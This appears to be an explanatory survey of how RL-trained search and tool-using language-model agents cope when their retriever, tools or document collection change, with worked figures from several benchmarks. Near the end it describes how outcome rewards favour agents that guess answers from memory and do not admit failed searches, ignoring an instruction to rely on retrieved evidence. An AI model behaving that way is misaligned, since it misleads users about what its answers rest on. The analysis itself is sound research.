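# Robustness and generalisation of trained search and tool-using agents when their environment changes

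## How trained search and tool agents work, and what can change around them

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It works as an agent when the software around it, called the harness, acts on some of that text, for example by running a search or calling a booking service. The harness then adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. A prompt alone can make a model work this way, but developers now also train models to plan, search and call tools well over many steps by adjusting their weights. They usually train and test an agent under the same conditions, with one search engine, one collection of documents and one list of tools. These conditions usually change once the agent is in use, because companies rename and withdraw tools, search providers alter their rankings, and documents go out of date.

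Researchers study robustness and generalisation to learn how much of a trained agent's skill survives such changes. *Reasoning RAG via System 1 or System 2* (Liang, Su and colleagues, June 2025), a survey of agents that retrieve documents, still listed this as an unsolved problem. It reported that trained agents had difficulty with unseen tools (such as a different type of retrieval), tools that failed, and changes in the available knowledge.

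### The loop of reasoning, action and observation

These agents commonly follow a pattern that goes back to *ReAct* (2022), a method for prompting a model to alternate between reasoning and action. Reasoning changes nothing outside the model and returns no observation. Each action, such as a search query, returns an observation that is added to the text the model reasons from next. The model repeats this cycle until it gives an answer.

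*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from an agent built by training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The question asks for the city and state where the singer behind the women's fragrance Curious was born. The agent first searches for the fragrance, and the observation it gets back is an encyclopaedia passage that names Britney Spears. It then searches for her birthplace and gets a passage that mentions McComb, Mississippi. The agent needs the first observation to write the second query, so a single search at the start would not be enough. Before answering, it runs a third search, for the location of McComb. Jin and colleagues interpret this as self-verification, but the reasoning text just before it could equally reflect confusion about whether "McComb, Mississippi" already contains a city and a state. A version of the same model trained without a search engine named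 Beyoncé as the singer and answered Houston.

The agent starts from a question $q$. At step $t$ it has a history $h_t = (q, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$ of the question, its past actions $a$ and the observations $o$ that came back. The policy is the rule encoded by the weights $\theta$, and it assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ to each possible next action. The environment is everything that supplies the observations.

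The harness is also one of these conditions. In *Search-R1*, it stops the model when the model produces the marker that closes a query, then fetches the three best-matching passages and inserts them between two other markers. If the model produces neither a query nor an answer, the harness adds a fixed message that the action was wrong and needs rethinking. The run ends after four actions, even if the model has not given an answer.

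### Imitation, reinforcement and the outcome reward

A prompted agent uses its base model's weights unchanged. Its instructions describe the available tools and how to call them, often with a few worked examples. Two surveys from 2025 disagree on how well prompting adapts to new conditions. Liang and colleagues call it adaptable across tasks because it needs no training. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search*, say that prompted systems rely on handcrafted templates and cannot adapt to unseen tasks or to a changing search environment. Both are general judgements, as neither survey compared how much performance a prompted and a trained agent lose under the same change of environment.

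Agents are trained in two main ways, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning. SFT starts from recorded successful runs and adjusts the model's weights to make each recorded action more probable given the history before it. Formally, it maximises the sum of $\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ over the recordings. Human annotation of every intermediate step is expensive, so developers often have a stronger system produce the runs, as in *MaskSearch* (2025). In *From Web Search towards Agentic Deep Research*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) criticise SFT for tying the model to static search patterns from past data, whereas reinforcement learning lets it explore and correct itself.

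Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no recorded runs. The model attempts each task itself, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Jin and colleagues used an outcome reward, which depends on the final answer alone: 1 if it matches the reference answer as a string, 0 otherwise. A correct answer in different words can therefore earn nothing, and a lucky guess earns as much as careful research. Their training maximises

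$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim P_\theta^{\mathcal{R}}}\big[r(\tau)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P_\theta^{\mathcal{R}} \,\big\|\, P_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\mathcal{R}}\big).$$

Here $\tau$ is a whole run on a training question, with the model's text and the search results interleaved, and $P_\theta^{\mathcal{R}}$ is the distribution of runs that the policy and the search engine $\mathcal{R}$ produce together. The first term is the average reward $r$ over these runs. The second is a penalty, with a small weight $\beta$, for drifting from a fixed reference model, measured by the KL divergence, which is a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Because the expectation depends on $\mathcal{R}$, the training average is over the histories that this particular engine produces.

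An outcome reward has to be spread over a long run. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), one of the algorithms that Jin and colleagues tried, does this by comparing several attempts at the same question. Suppose the model makes five attempts and two succeed. The mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.49, so each successful attempt scores $(1-0.4)/0.49 \approx 1.2$ and each failed one about $-0.8$. Training then makes the model's tokens in the successful attempts more probable, including those for any superfluous search, and its tokens in the failed attempts less probable.

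In *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested two rewards for intermediate steps. With Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common training algorithm, a reward for output in the correct format raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average score from 0.303 to 0.389. A reward for retrieving passages that contain the answer did not consistently improve scores, and with PPO it lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's average from 0.434 to 0.419.

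With the plain outcome reward, the 7-billion-parameter agent in *Search-R1* averaged 0.431 over seven question sets. The same base model averaged 0.276 after RL without a search engine. The instruction-tuned version of that model, with no agent training, averaged 0.304 when it retrieved documents once and then answered. Five of the seven sets supplied no training questions, and Jin and colleagues present the gains on those five as out-of-distribution results. That label is fair for the questions, but the retriever, the number of passages and the corpus, a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, stayed the same throughout, so these scores don't measure how the agent performs when its environment changes.

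#### Why training skips the retrieved text

A search agent's run contains retrieved passages as well as the model's own text. If training treated every token alike, it would push the model to reproduce the passages in successful runs. Developers therefore mask the retrieved tokens so that only the model's own tokens count in the loss, the quantity that training minimises. *R1-Searcher* (2025) explains that the documents are observations from the environment, which the model is not meant to generate. *R-Search* (2025) says that unmasked documents add noise to the updates and pull them away from the intended goal. *MaskSearch* applies the same mask in supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

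Jin and colleagues trained agents with and without the mask. The mask raised the average score across seven question sets from 0.343 to 0.431 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 0.262 to 0.303 for the 3-billion-parameter model, although the smaller model did slightly worse with it on two of the sets. The mask does not protect the agent from bad documents, because retrieved text stays in the history and every later action depends on it.

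The search results an agent sees during training may also affect the policy it learns. When Jin and colleagues trained agents with one, three or five passages per search, the average scores were 0.375, 0.431 and 0.400. They suspect that one passage too often misses the answer, while five add enough irrelevant text to make the model less likely to use what it retrieves. They did not test that explanation separately.

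### Where the environment can change

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in training and the conditions in use. For an agent, it can occur in four places, which Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) formalised for a controlled sandbox study.

User requests may change, as when someone asks about the perfume in slang or buries the question in a long message. The tools may change too, as when a developer renames the search tool, changes its parameters, alters what it does, or adds another tool. The observations may also change, so that the agent calls a familiar tool as usual and gets back an error, an empty result, an unfamiliar format or worse documents. Finally, the whole domain can change, for instance from encyclopaedia questions to hotel bookings. Requests, tools and observations are then all new, and only the abstract plan (find one fact, then use it to find the next)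 carries over.

The boundaries are not always sharp. Replacing the search engine behind an unchanged tool name is a shift in observations, because the change does not appear in the tool schema, the written definition of the tool. If the new engine also expects a different style of query, the tool has changed as well.

Robustness and generalisation are separate properties, though authors often use the words loosely. A robust agent keeps its performance on a familiar kind of task when something in the environment is disturbed. An agent generalises when it succeeds on tasks, tools or environments that were absent from training. An agent that still finds the singer's birthplace when half the passages are irrelevant is robust in that respect, but it may be unable to use a tool it wasn't trained on. Another agent might learn to use new tools from their descriptions, yet repeat the same failed call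 five times when a server goes down.

### Why a high reward leaves other conditions open

The main theoretical reason to expect trouble needs nothing beyond the definitions above. The probability of a run is a product of two kinds of factor, the policy's choices and the environment's replies:

$$P(\text{run}) = P(q)\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid h_t)\,P_{\text{env}}(o_t\mid h_t,a_t).$$

If two policies assign the same probabilities to actions after every history that can arise in training, they produce the same runs equally often. Their first actions have the same distribution, so the environment's replies do too, and the same holds at every later step. The two policies therefore earn the same average reward. The penalty term, which compares each policy with the reference model over these runs, is also the same for both. The policies may differ completely after any other history, because the objective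 contains no term for histories that training never produces.

Suppose a search tool is named "web_search" throughout training and described as returning encyclopaedia passages. One policy learns to choose the tool by its description. Another learns to output "web_search" whenever its reasoning has identified a missing fact, regardless of the description. In training, both make the same calls and answer, say, 80% of the questions. If an engineer then renames the tool "find_passages" and changes nothing else, the policy that uses the description still scores 80%. The policy that memorised the name calls a tool that no longer exists, and can answer only the questions the model can answer from memory, perhaps 20%. If the engineer instead keeps the old name but attaches it to a search of the office calendar, the memorising policy fails again, this time without an error message.

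Variation in training can break the tie, but a little variation makes only a small difference to the average reward. If one training run in a hundred used a renamed tool, the memorising policy would average $0.99 \times 80\% + 0.01 \times 20\% = 79.4\%$. Training would have to detect a difference of 0.6 percentage points from rewards that are each either 0 or 1.

Reward does not determine whether training selects the memorising policy. That depends on the tendencies of the base model, the order of the examples and the size of the updates. There is some reason for optimism, because a base model has processed a great deal of software documentation. Its output may already depend on tool descriptions, and light training may preserve that dependence. However, all of a model's behaviour depends on the same weights, so training on one set of histories also changes its behaviour after others, in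 ways that no reward has checked. Experiments are needed to show which effect is stronger.

The argument predates language agents. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues studied models that make single predictions, in fields such as medical imaging and language processing. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Models that differed only in their random training seed scored similarly on ordinary tests but differently on stress tests, which measure behaviour under a deliberate change.

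D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural conflict, in which the training data favour the wrong solution. Their example of structural conflict is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks helped to predict the label in the training images but would be missing in use. Agents can fail in both ways. Memorising a tool's name is a case of underspecification, because using the tool's description would have scored just as well in training. Training only on questions that have answers creates a structural conflict, because a guess never scores lower than admitting failure, so the reward favours guessing. More training of the same sort might fix neither problem. Varying the tool names could be enough to fix the first, but the second needs a different reward or different tasks.

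In RL the problem showed itself in games and simulated robots. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a field that had long tested agents in exactly the environment that trained them, and whose policies often failed on slightly altered levels. They formalise the matter with a context $c$, a setting that fixes one version of the environment, such as the seed that generates a game level. For a search agent the context would include the retriever, the corpus and the tool definitions. Training covers one set of contexts, $C_{\text{train}}$, testing another, $C_{\text{test}}$, and the generalisation gap is the difference in average return between them:

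$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = R(\pi, C_{\text{train}}) - R(\pi, C_{\text{test}}).$$

Kirk and colleagues advise against relying on the generalisation gap alone. A policy that acts at random has a gap of about zero, and an easier test set can hide a weakness. They also argue that nobody can improve generalisation across all possible shifts, because the range is so broad that a gain on some may reduce performance on others. One can even construct environments where an agent cannot succeed in new contexts without prior knowledge of those contexts. Anyone claiming that an agent generalises therefore needs to specify which change they mean and what assumption makes success possible.

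Agents of that period typically started from random weights. Today's language agents start from a base model with broad knowledge, which makes training more likely to settle on a sensible policy. But different policies can still score equally well in training, and the reward doesn't determine which of them the agent learns.

### How errors accumulate

When a change in the environment makes an agent slightly less reliable at each step, its success rate over a whole task can fall sharply. If a task has $n$ steps, each step succeeds independently with probability $p$, and any error is fatal, then the agent completes the task with probability $p^n$. For a ten-step task, that probability is 82% when each step is 98% reliable and 35% when each is 90% reliable.

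*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) derives the number of steps an agent can complete with probability $s$ as $H = \ln s / \ln p$, where $p$ is the reliability of each step. For a success rate of one half, 98% reliability allows about 34 steps and 99% allows about 69, so one percentage point doubles the length. The paper concludes that small gains in step accuracy allow much longer tasks. By the same formula, a small loss of accuracy when the environment changes can make the achievable tasks much shorter. If a changed tool lowered step reliability from 98% to 90%, a test of single tool calls would show a modest loss, but the length of task that the agent completes half the time would fall from about 34 steps to fewer than seven.

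Real agents break the assumptions behind the formula, for example by recovering from errors. An agent that gets 90% of steps right and repairs half its errors has an effective reliability of 95% per step, so it completes ten steps about 60% of the time. Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), found that a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task could account for the results of agents at the time. Under this model, doubling a task's length squares the probability of success. Ord took the fit as a sign that agents recovered poorly from earlier mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, nevertheless reports that in a sample of failed runs, a later model adapted to its mistakes markedly more often than a 2023 version of GPT-4, which tended to repeat the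 failed action.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports that Ord has since revised his view, concluding in 2026 that the risk of failure declines as a task goes on. The paper warns against inferring this decline from a curve of success rate by task length, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks also produces an apparent decline. Suppose half the tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per step and half carry a 20% risk. The average risk at the first step is 10.5%. After ten steps, most runs on the hard tasks have failed, so most of the remaining runs are on easy tasks and the average risk has dropped to about 3%, even though the risk per step within each task has not changed. Repeated runs of the same task are needed to distinguish a real decline within tasks from the effect of mixing them.

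Independence also fails when one error causes the next. If the first search about the fragrance had led the agent to Beyoncé, the second would have returned a correct birthplace for the wrong person, and no later step would have looked faulty. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compares several task families and finds one of the steepest declines where each step edits the previous step's result, because a single early error invalidates everything after it. The largest models showed the same pattern, and task structure mattered almost as much as model capability.

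When errors cluster in this way, average step accuracy is a poor guide to how often whole runs succeed. If nine runs in ten are flawless and the tenth goes wrong at the first step and stays wrong, step accuracy and the share of runs that succeed are both 90%. For ten-step runs, the formula would predict a success rate of only 35%.

Training may also have barely covered the situation an agent is in just after it makes an error. Recordings of flawless runs, the simplest SFT data, contain no examples of recovery. RL does include the model's own mistakes, but only those that arose in the training environment, and in *Search-R1* only within runs of at most four actions. Neither covers an unfamiliar error message at the sixth step of a longer task, so the training reward never determined how the agent should respond to one.

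## Replacing the search engine

Developers often cannot train an agent with the search engine it will later use, because training requires a very large number of searches and a commercial engine may be too expensive or restrict access. They may instead train the agent with a free local retriever. Jin and colleagues tested this kind of change in their May 2025 study of search agents. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model several times, each time with a different retriever over the same 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and then swapped the retrievers at test time.

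### Keyword search and embedding search

BM25, a standard method of keyword search, ranks documents by the words they share with the query. Up to a constant factor, a document $d$ gets this score for a query $q$:

$$\text{score}(q,d)=\sum_{w\in q}\text{IDF}(w)\,\frac{f(w,d)}{f(w,d)+k_1\big(1-b+b\,|d|/L\big)}.$$

Here $f(w,d)$ is the number of times $w$ occurs in document $d$, $\text{IDF}(w)$ is a weight that is larger for rarer words, $|d|$ is the document's length and $L$ is the average document length in the corpus. $k_1$ controls how quickly further repetitions of a word stop adding to the score, and $b$ controls the penalty on long documents. BM25 needs no training, but a passage saying that a singer "was born in" a town scores nothing for the query word "birthplace".

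E5 is an embedding retriever. It uses a neural network to turn the query and every passage into vectors, then returns the passages whose vectors have the largest dot product with the query's. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors, so a passage can match the query without sharing any words with it. Jin and colleagues used an exact version, which compares the query with every passage, and an approximate version, which uses an index called HNSW and runs faster but sometimes misses the best passages.

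### What the agents learned with each engine

Jin and colleagues trained the agents with PPO and gave them three passages per search. As an extreme case, they added an engine that returned random passages. When each agent was tested with the engine it had trained with, the average score over seven question sets was 0.430 with exact E5, 0.379 with approximate E5, 0.352 with BM25 and 0.241 with random passages. This order did not hold on every set; on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article, the BM25 agent outscored the approximate-E5 agent, 0.404 to 0.372.

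The agents also learned to search at different rates. The agent trained with random passages soon stopped searching. The one trained with BM25 searched more as training went on, which Jin and colleagues attribute to the need for several refined queries when retrieval is poor. The one trained with E5 settled on a moderate number of searches.

Their example transcripts show the difference on a question about which Hells Angels member stabbed someone at a 1969 rock concert. The agent trained on random passages did not search, assumed the concert was Woodstock and answered "Manson". The BM25 agent identified the concert as Altamont with its first search. It then sent two almost identical queries, got the same irrelevant passage about the Rolling Stones as the top result both times, and gave a wrong name. The E5 agent searched only once, found an article about the victim's death and answered correctly.

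Giving up on search was a reasonable policy in an environment where search never helped. It is a structural conflict in D'Amour and colleagues' sense. It would also block any later improvement, because an agent that never searches gives the same answers whether the engine returns noise or perfect documents.

### Training engine against test engine

Jin and colleagues took the three agents trained with working engines and tested each with all three of those engines and with Google. The table gives the agents' scores on Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that require combining facts. The row means are calculated from Jin and colleagues' figures.

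| Training engine | BM25 at test | E5 (approximate) at test | E5 (exact) at test | Google at test | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.280 | 0.432 | 0.424 | 0.496 | 0.408 |
| E5 (approximate) | 0.240 | 0.400 | 0.440 | 0.528 | 0.402 |
| E5 (exact) | 0.312 | 0.400 | 0.424 | 0.560 | 0.424 |
| Column mean | 0.277 | 0.411 | 0.429 | 0.528 | |

Jin and colleagues conclude that agents trained with one search engine generalise strongly to others, and that a more powerful engine at test time consistently improves results. Replacing BM25 with Google at test time raises the mean score from 0.277 to 0.528, while changing the training engine moves the mean only between 0.402 and 0.424.

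The first conclusion fits the numbers well. If the agents had specialised in their own engines, they would do best with those engines. Excluding Google, they averaged 0.368 on Bamboogle with their own engine and 0.375 with another. They also averaged less with their own engine on the other two sets, scoring 0.283 against 0.300 on 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA and 0.226 against 0.231 on 189 short factual questions from SimpleQA.

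The second conclusion is less secure. On GPQA, the agents' mean score with each engine is between 0.293 and 0.313. On SimpleQA, they average only 0.175 with approximate E5, below the 0.254 they average with BM25, although they average 0.582 with Google.

### What 125 questions can show

An accuracy of $p$ measured on $n$ questions has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For $p=0.4$ and $n=125$, this is 0.044, so the 95% margin is about 0.086 either way, or 11 questions. A difference between two agents includes the error of both, and if those errors were independent, it would have to exceed about 0.12 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

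However, the agents answered the same questions, which removes some of the noise. The standard error of the difference then depends mainly on how often exactly one of the two agents is right. If that happens on 20% of the questions, the standard error is about $\sqrt{0.2/125}=0.04$ and the threshold falls to about 0.08.

The largest gap between training engines in any column of the table is 0.072, or nine questions, which is below both thresholds. The results are compatible with no effect of the training engine, but also with a real effect of five points. At the same rate of disagreement, a test would need about 630 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Jin and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so we don't know how much scores would vary between two agents trained with the same engine.

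The difference between BM25 and Google is far too large to be sampling error. But Google searches the live web, so it changes both the documents and their ranking, and we can't tell from its column how much each contributed. The matrix also lacks an untrained model with access to the same engines, which might gain just as much from Google. The experiment therefore supports the claim that search skill persists when the engine changes, but not the claim that agent training produced this robustness.

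### A weaker engine or a policy that fails to adapt

When an agent's score falls after a swap, the new engine may simply be worse, or the agent may be using it badly. The matrix allows a rough separation. Let $A(i,j)$ be the accuracy of an agent trained with engine $i$ and tested with engine $j$. The loss from moving the agent from $i$ to $j$ is

$$A(i,i)-A(i,j)=\big[A(i,i)-A(j,j)\big]+\big[A(j,j)-A(i,j)\big].$$

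The first bracket compares two agents that each use the engine they trained on, so it reflects the quality of the engines. The second compares the moved agent with one trained on the new engine, so it measures the failure to adapt.

The agent trained with exact E5 scores 0.424 on Bamboogle with that engine and 0.312 with BM25, a loss of 0.112. The agent trained with BM25 scores 0.280 with BM25. The part of the loss due to the engine is therefore 0.144 (0.424 − 0.280), and the part due to adaptation is −0.032 (0.280 − 0.312). Because the adaptation part is slightly negative, the weaker engine accounts for the whole loss, within the limits of the sample.

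The agent trained on the new engine may itself have learned a poor policy, as the one trained on random passages did. Both agents could then perform far worse with BM25 than a better policy would, and this comparison would not show it because the second bracket would still be close to zero.

### Harder questions over a fixed corpus

Bamboogle questions usually take only a few searches. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides a harder test, with 830 questions that are difficult even for people to research and a fixed corpus of 100,195 web documents. Human annotators checked that the corpus contains the evidence for each answer. Every agent searches the same corpus, so changing the retriever changes only which documents the agent gets. Each search returned the first 512 tokens of each of five documents.

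The benchmark compared BM25 with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a newer and much larger embedding retriever than E5. It included a 32-billion-parameter version of Search-R1. The language model gpt-oss-20b appears twice because users can set how much it reasons before acting.

| Agent | Accuracy with BM25 | Accuracy with Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Searches per question (BM25 / embedding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, 32B | 3.86% | 10.36% | 1.78 / 1.69 |
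| Qwen3-32B | 3.49% | 10.36% | 0.92 / 0.94 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 4.11% | 13.37% | 1.89 / 1.87 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 21.08% | 34.58% | 26.87 / 23.87 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.54% | 36.14% | 11.22 / 10.24 |
| GPT-5 | 55.90% | 70.12% | 23.23 / 21.74 |

Every agent did better with the embedding retriever. GPT-5 gained 14.2 points and Search-R1 gained 6.5, but GPT-5's accuracy rose by a quarter while Search-R1's nearly tripled. Which agent was more sensitive to the retriever therefore depends on whether the change is measured in points or as a proportion. Search-R1's smaller gain in points isn't evidence of robustness, because its accuracy was low with either retriever.

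The benchmark also shows that some agents can find much of the evidence even with a poor search engine. With the full question as the query, BM25's top five results contained only 1.2% of the evidence documents, compared with 14.5% for the embedding retriever. Yet GPT-5 found 61.7% of the evidence with BM25, using about 23 searches per run. Search-R1 found only 2.6% with the same engine and documents, so the difference came from the agents.

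At high effort with BM25, gpt-oss-20b scored 21.08%, more than the 13.37% the same model scored at low effort with the better retriever. Higher effort brings more reasoning as well as more searches, so the gain is not due to persistence alone.

Search-R1's low score does not show that its training made it worse at using unfamiliar search engines. Qwen3-32B, which lacks that training, scored about the same with even fewer searches. But Qwen3-32B belongs to a later generation than the Qwen2.5 models that Jin and colleagues trained, so comparing the two scores does not isolate the effect of the training. Search-R1's training questions and its limit of four actions per run did little to encourage long searches. Chen and colleagues listed as an open question how well an agent trained with BM25 would transfer to an embedding-based search tool on tasks like these.

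Finding the evidence was a much bigger obstacle than reading it. When Chen and colleagues supplied all the evidence documents directly, Qwen3-32B answered 83.25% of the questions correctly. GPT-4.1 reached 93.49%, compared with 14.58% when it had to search with BM25.

### When the ranking of engines reverses

In *SAGE*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that BM25 outperformed embedding retrievers on a benchmark of 1,200 questions about scientific papers. Their main agent was DR Tulu, an open model trained with RL to write research reports. On the questions with a single correct paper, it scored 75.8% with BM25, 46.9% with gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct and 38.7% with ReasonIR. The last two are embedding retrievers built on language models, and ReasonIR was trained specifically for queries that require reasoning.

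Hu and colleagues also tested the 32-billion-parameter Search-R1:

| Retriever | Accuracy, single-paper questions | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 35.0% | 1.21 |
| gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct | 17.5% | 1.24 |
| ReasonIR | 12.9% | 1.21 |

Accuracy fell by almost two thirds between the best and worst retrievers, while the number of searches hardly changed. On open-ended questions, the number of searches also stayed between 1.1 and 1.2. The policy seems not to adapt, since one that responded to poor results would at least sometimes search again. Jin and colleagues trained their 32-billion-parameter model with E5, so Search-R1 probably did best here with the type of engine it had not trained on. How well the engine suited the documents seems to have mattered more than the model's familiarity with it.

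DR Tulu did vary its number of searches, but not in line with the quality of the results. It searched 7.5 times per question with BM25, 8.8 times with ReasonIR and only 4.8 times with gte-Qwen, where its score was 29 points lower than with BM25. In one run, ReasonIR returned papers with "physics-informed" in the title, and the agent relied more on that phrase in its next queries. Each round of results then took it further from the paper it needed.

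Hu and colleagues give several reasons for the reversal. Their documents are about twice as long as those in BrowseComp-Plus, and the evidence is more scattered. For 86.5% of BrowseComp-Plus questions, the answer appears in the first 512 tokens of at least one answer-bearing document, which favours a retriever that indexes only the start of each text. DR Tulu also writes queries as strings of keywords, which suit BM25. Keyword queries cannot be the whole explanation, because Search-R1 writes natural-language queries and still scored twice as high with BM25 as with the better embedding retriever.

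### How settings and query style change the result

The conditions an agent faces depend on the search engine's settings as well as on which engine it uses. In *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research*, Meng, Ou and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-20b to investigate why BM25 had done so badly on BrowseComp-Plus. The benchmark had used BM25's default settings, $k_1=0.9$ and $b=0.4$, which penalise length only mildly, on documents that average nearly 8,000 tokens.

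The default settings can rank a long document above a short one even when the long one uses the query word less often relative to its length. Suppose one document of average length uses a query word twice, and another, five times as long, uses it six times. With the default settings, the word contributes 0.69 to the short document's score and 0.72 to the long one's, before IDF weighting. With $k_1=10$ and $b=1$, it contributes 0.17 and 0.11, so the short document scores higher.

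Meng and colleagues left the agent unchanged and varied how BM25 indexed and scored the text:

| What BM25 searched | Settings | Agent's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full documents | default | 25.9% |
| Full documents | $k_1=3.8$, $b=0.87$ | 44.3% |
| Full documents | $k_1=10$, $b=1$ | 50.6% |
| First 512 tokens of each document | default | 51.3% |
| Passages of at most 250 words | default | 57.2% |

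With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the same agent scored 42.1% on documents and 41.7% on passages. On full documents, BM25 thus went from 16 points behind the embedding retriever to slightly ahead of it, with no change to the agent or the corpus. The 50.6% is somewhat inflated because Meng and colleagues chose its settings using the test questions. The 44.3% does not have this problem because its settings came from a different retrieval task. The passage result also reflects a change in what the agent reads, since short passages leave room for more searches before the model's context is full.

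When Meng and colleagues reran gpt-oss-20b with the embedding retriever, they measured 42.1%, up from the 34.6% that Chen and colleagues had measured. They link the improvement to a newer version of the software that runs the model. The 7.5-point difference is larger than any gap between training engines in Jin and colleagues' Bamboogle matrix.

The embedding retriever did poorly partly because of the way agents write queries. A typical query was *"61,880" football attendance*, with quotation marks for an exact match, whereas embedding retrievers are trained mostly on natural-language questions. Meng and colleagues used a second model to rewrite each query as a full question before it reached the engine, with the agent's latest reasoning as context. This query became "What football match had an attendance of 61,880?" On passages, the rewriting raised accuracy with Qwen3-Embedding-8B from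 41.7% to 45.9%, but lowered it slightly with BM25, from 57.2% to 55.7%.

Rewriting the queries tests the mismatch between policy and retriever more directly than swapping the engine does, because the agent and the engine both stay the same. It closed about 4 points of the 15.5-point gap between the embedding retriever and BM25. The rest may be due to weaker retrieval of these passages, or to mismatch that the rewriting did not remove. An agent that learned to phrase its queries for the engine it uses might not need the extra model. Hu and colleagues raise the possibility of such training but did not test it.

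### When the agent finds the document and still fails

Better-ranked results do not help an agent that cannot use them. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents search the BrowseComp-Plus files with terminal commands such as grep, which finds exact strings, instead of a retriever. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80.0% this way and 69.0% with the retriever Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

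The terminal version solved 176 questions that the retriever version did not. For 142 of these, the retriever version had found at least one document containing the answer, and for 59 it had found all such documents. Li and colleagues attribute the advantage mainly to the terminal agent's ability to check exact phrases and read the text around them. On a sample of 100 questions, the smaller GPT-5.4 nano scored 32% with BM25, 45% with the embedding retriever, 61% with only grep and a file reader, and 73% with a full terminal.

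These comparisons change the tools and parts of the harness along with the engine, so they don't isolate the effect of retrieval. They also don't show that every agent could make the switch. Models built partly for programming have probably seen many terminal commands in training, whereas Search-R1 learned to act only by writing a query and receiving passages.

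## Moving from a fixed document collection to the live web

Jin and colleagues swapped retrievers but kept the same corpus. An agent that moves from a stored corpus to the live web gets different documents as well as a different search engine. Some pages no longer exist or fail to load, others have changed since the last search, and many results are irrelevant. The web also contains facts newer than anything in the model's training data.

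### Why developers train on a frozen corpus

A frozen corpus is cheap to search, but *SearchGym* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) estimates that live search costs more than $500 for one pass through 30,000 training questions. With eight attempts per question and three searches per attempt, the agent makes 720,000 searches, and the developer pays for them again in every new training run.

A local index is also fast. The one in *SearchGym* responds in under 50 milliseconds. *DeepResearcher* (Zheng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) trained on the live web and had to handle thousands of simultaneous requests, while providers imposed limits such as 200 per second. It spread the work over 50 servers. Some websites blocked the crawler by returning irrelevant content or nothing.

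Results on a frozen corpus are also easier to compare. Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *CMASS*, point out that pages and rankings change on the live web, so an agent's score can change even if the agent stays the same.

Researchers disagree about whether to train agents on the live web, given its instability. Zheng and colleagues argue for doing so, because training on a fixed corpus assumes that it contains all the necessary information. *LiteResearcher* (2026) identifies the noise and instability of the real web as the main obstacle to RL, and instead trains agents in an isolated imitation of the web.

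Pages that fail to load add noise to training. Suppose eight attempts at a question all choose the right page, but it loads in only four of them. GRPO then reinforces the wording of those four attempts, although all eight made the same choice. The effect of these random failures averages out over many questions, but it slows learning. But an agent that never encounters a failed page in training never earns a reward for trying another one.

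Even training on the live web can hide some of the web's instability from an agent. Zheng and colleagues' system retried failed requests and reused stored results when the agent repeated a query within a set period, such as seven days, so the agent encountered fewer failures and changes than it otherwise would have.

### How missing documents reward guessing

A fixed document collection can lack the evidence for some of the training questions. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) checked the 2018 copy of Wikipedia that Search-R1 and many later agents trained on. They found that it lacked 295,331 of the documents marked as evidence in three sets of multi-step questions. Of the 9,000 training questions they drew from these sets, 3,321 (37%) depended on evidence the agent could not retrieve.

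If every attempt at these questions fails, all the rewards are equal and GRPO makes no update. But the questions can still do harm, because the model sometimes already knows the answer and some attempts can succeed.

Suppose an agent has to find the birthplace of the singer behind the fragrance Curious, but the corpus lacks the article on that fragrance. Its first search returns passages about other perfumes. In two of eight attempts, the agent names Britney Spears from memory, searches for her birthplace and answers McComb, Mississippi. In the other six, it names the wrong singer or reports that it found nothing. The mean reward is 0.25, so GRPO gives each successful attempt an advantage of about 1.7 and each failed one about $-0.6$.

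Training therefore makes the model more likely to name a singer without evidence, and less likely to search carefully and admit that it found nothing. Over hundreds of such questions, training favours answering from memory when a search fails. This may work for famous singers, but it is likely to fail on obscure facts and on facts that have changed. Zhao and colleagues instructed the model to base its answers strictly on retrieved information, but the reward did not check whether it had.

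Correct guesses can have this effect even when they are rare. If each guess independently has a 5% chance of being correct, a group of eight guesses contains both correct and incorrect ones with probability $1-0.05^8-0.95^8 \approx 0.34$.

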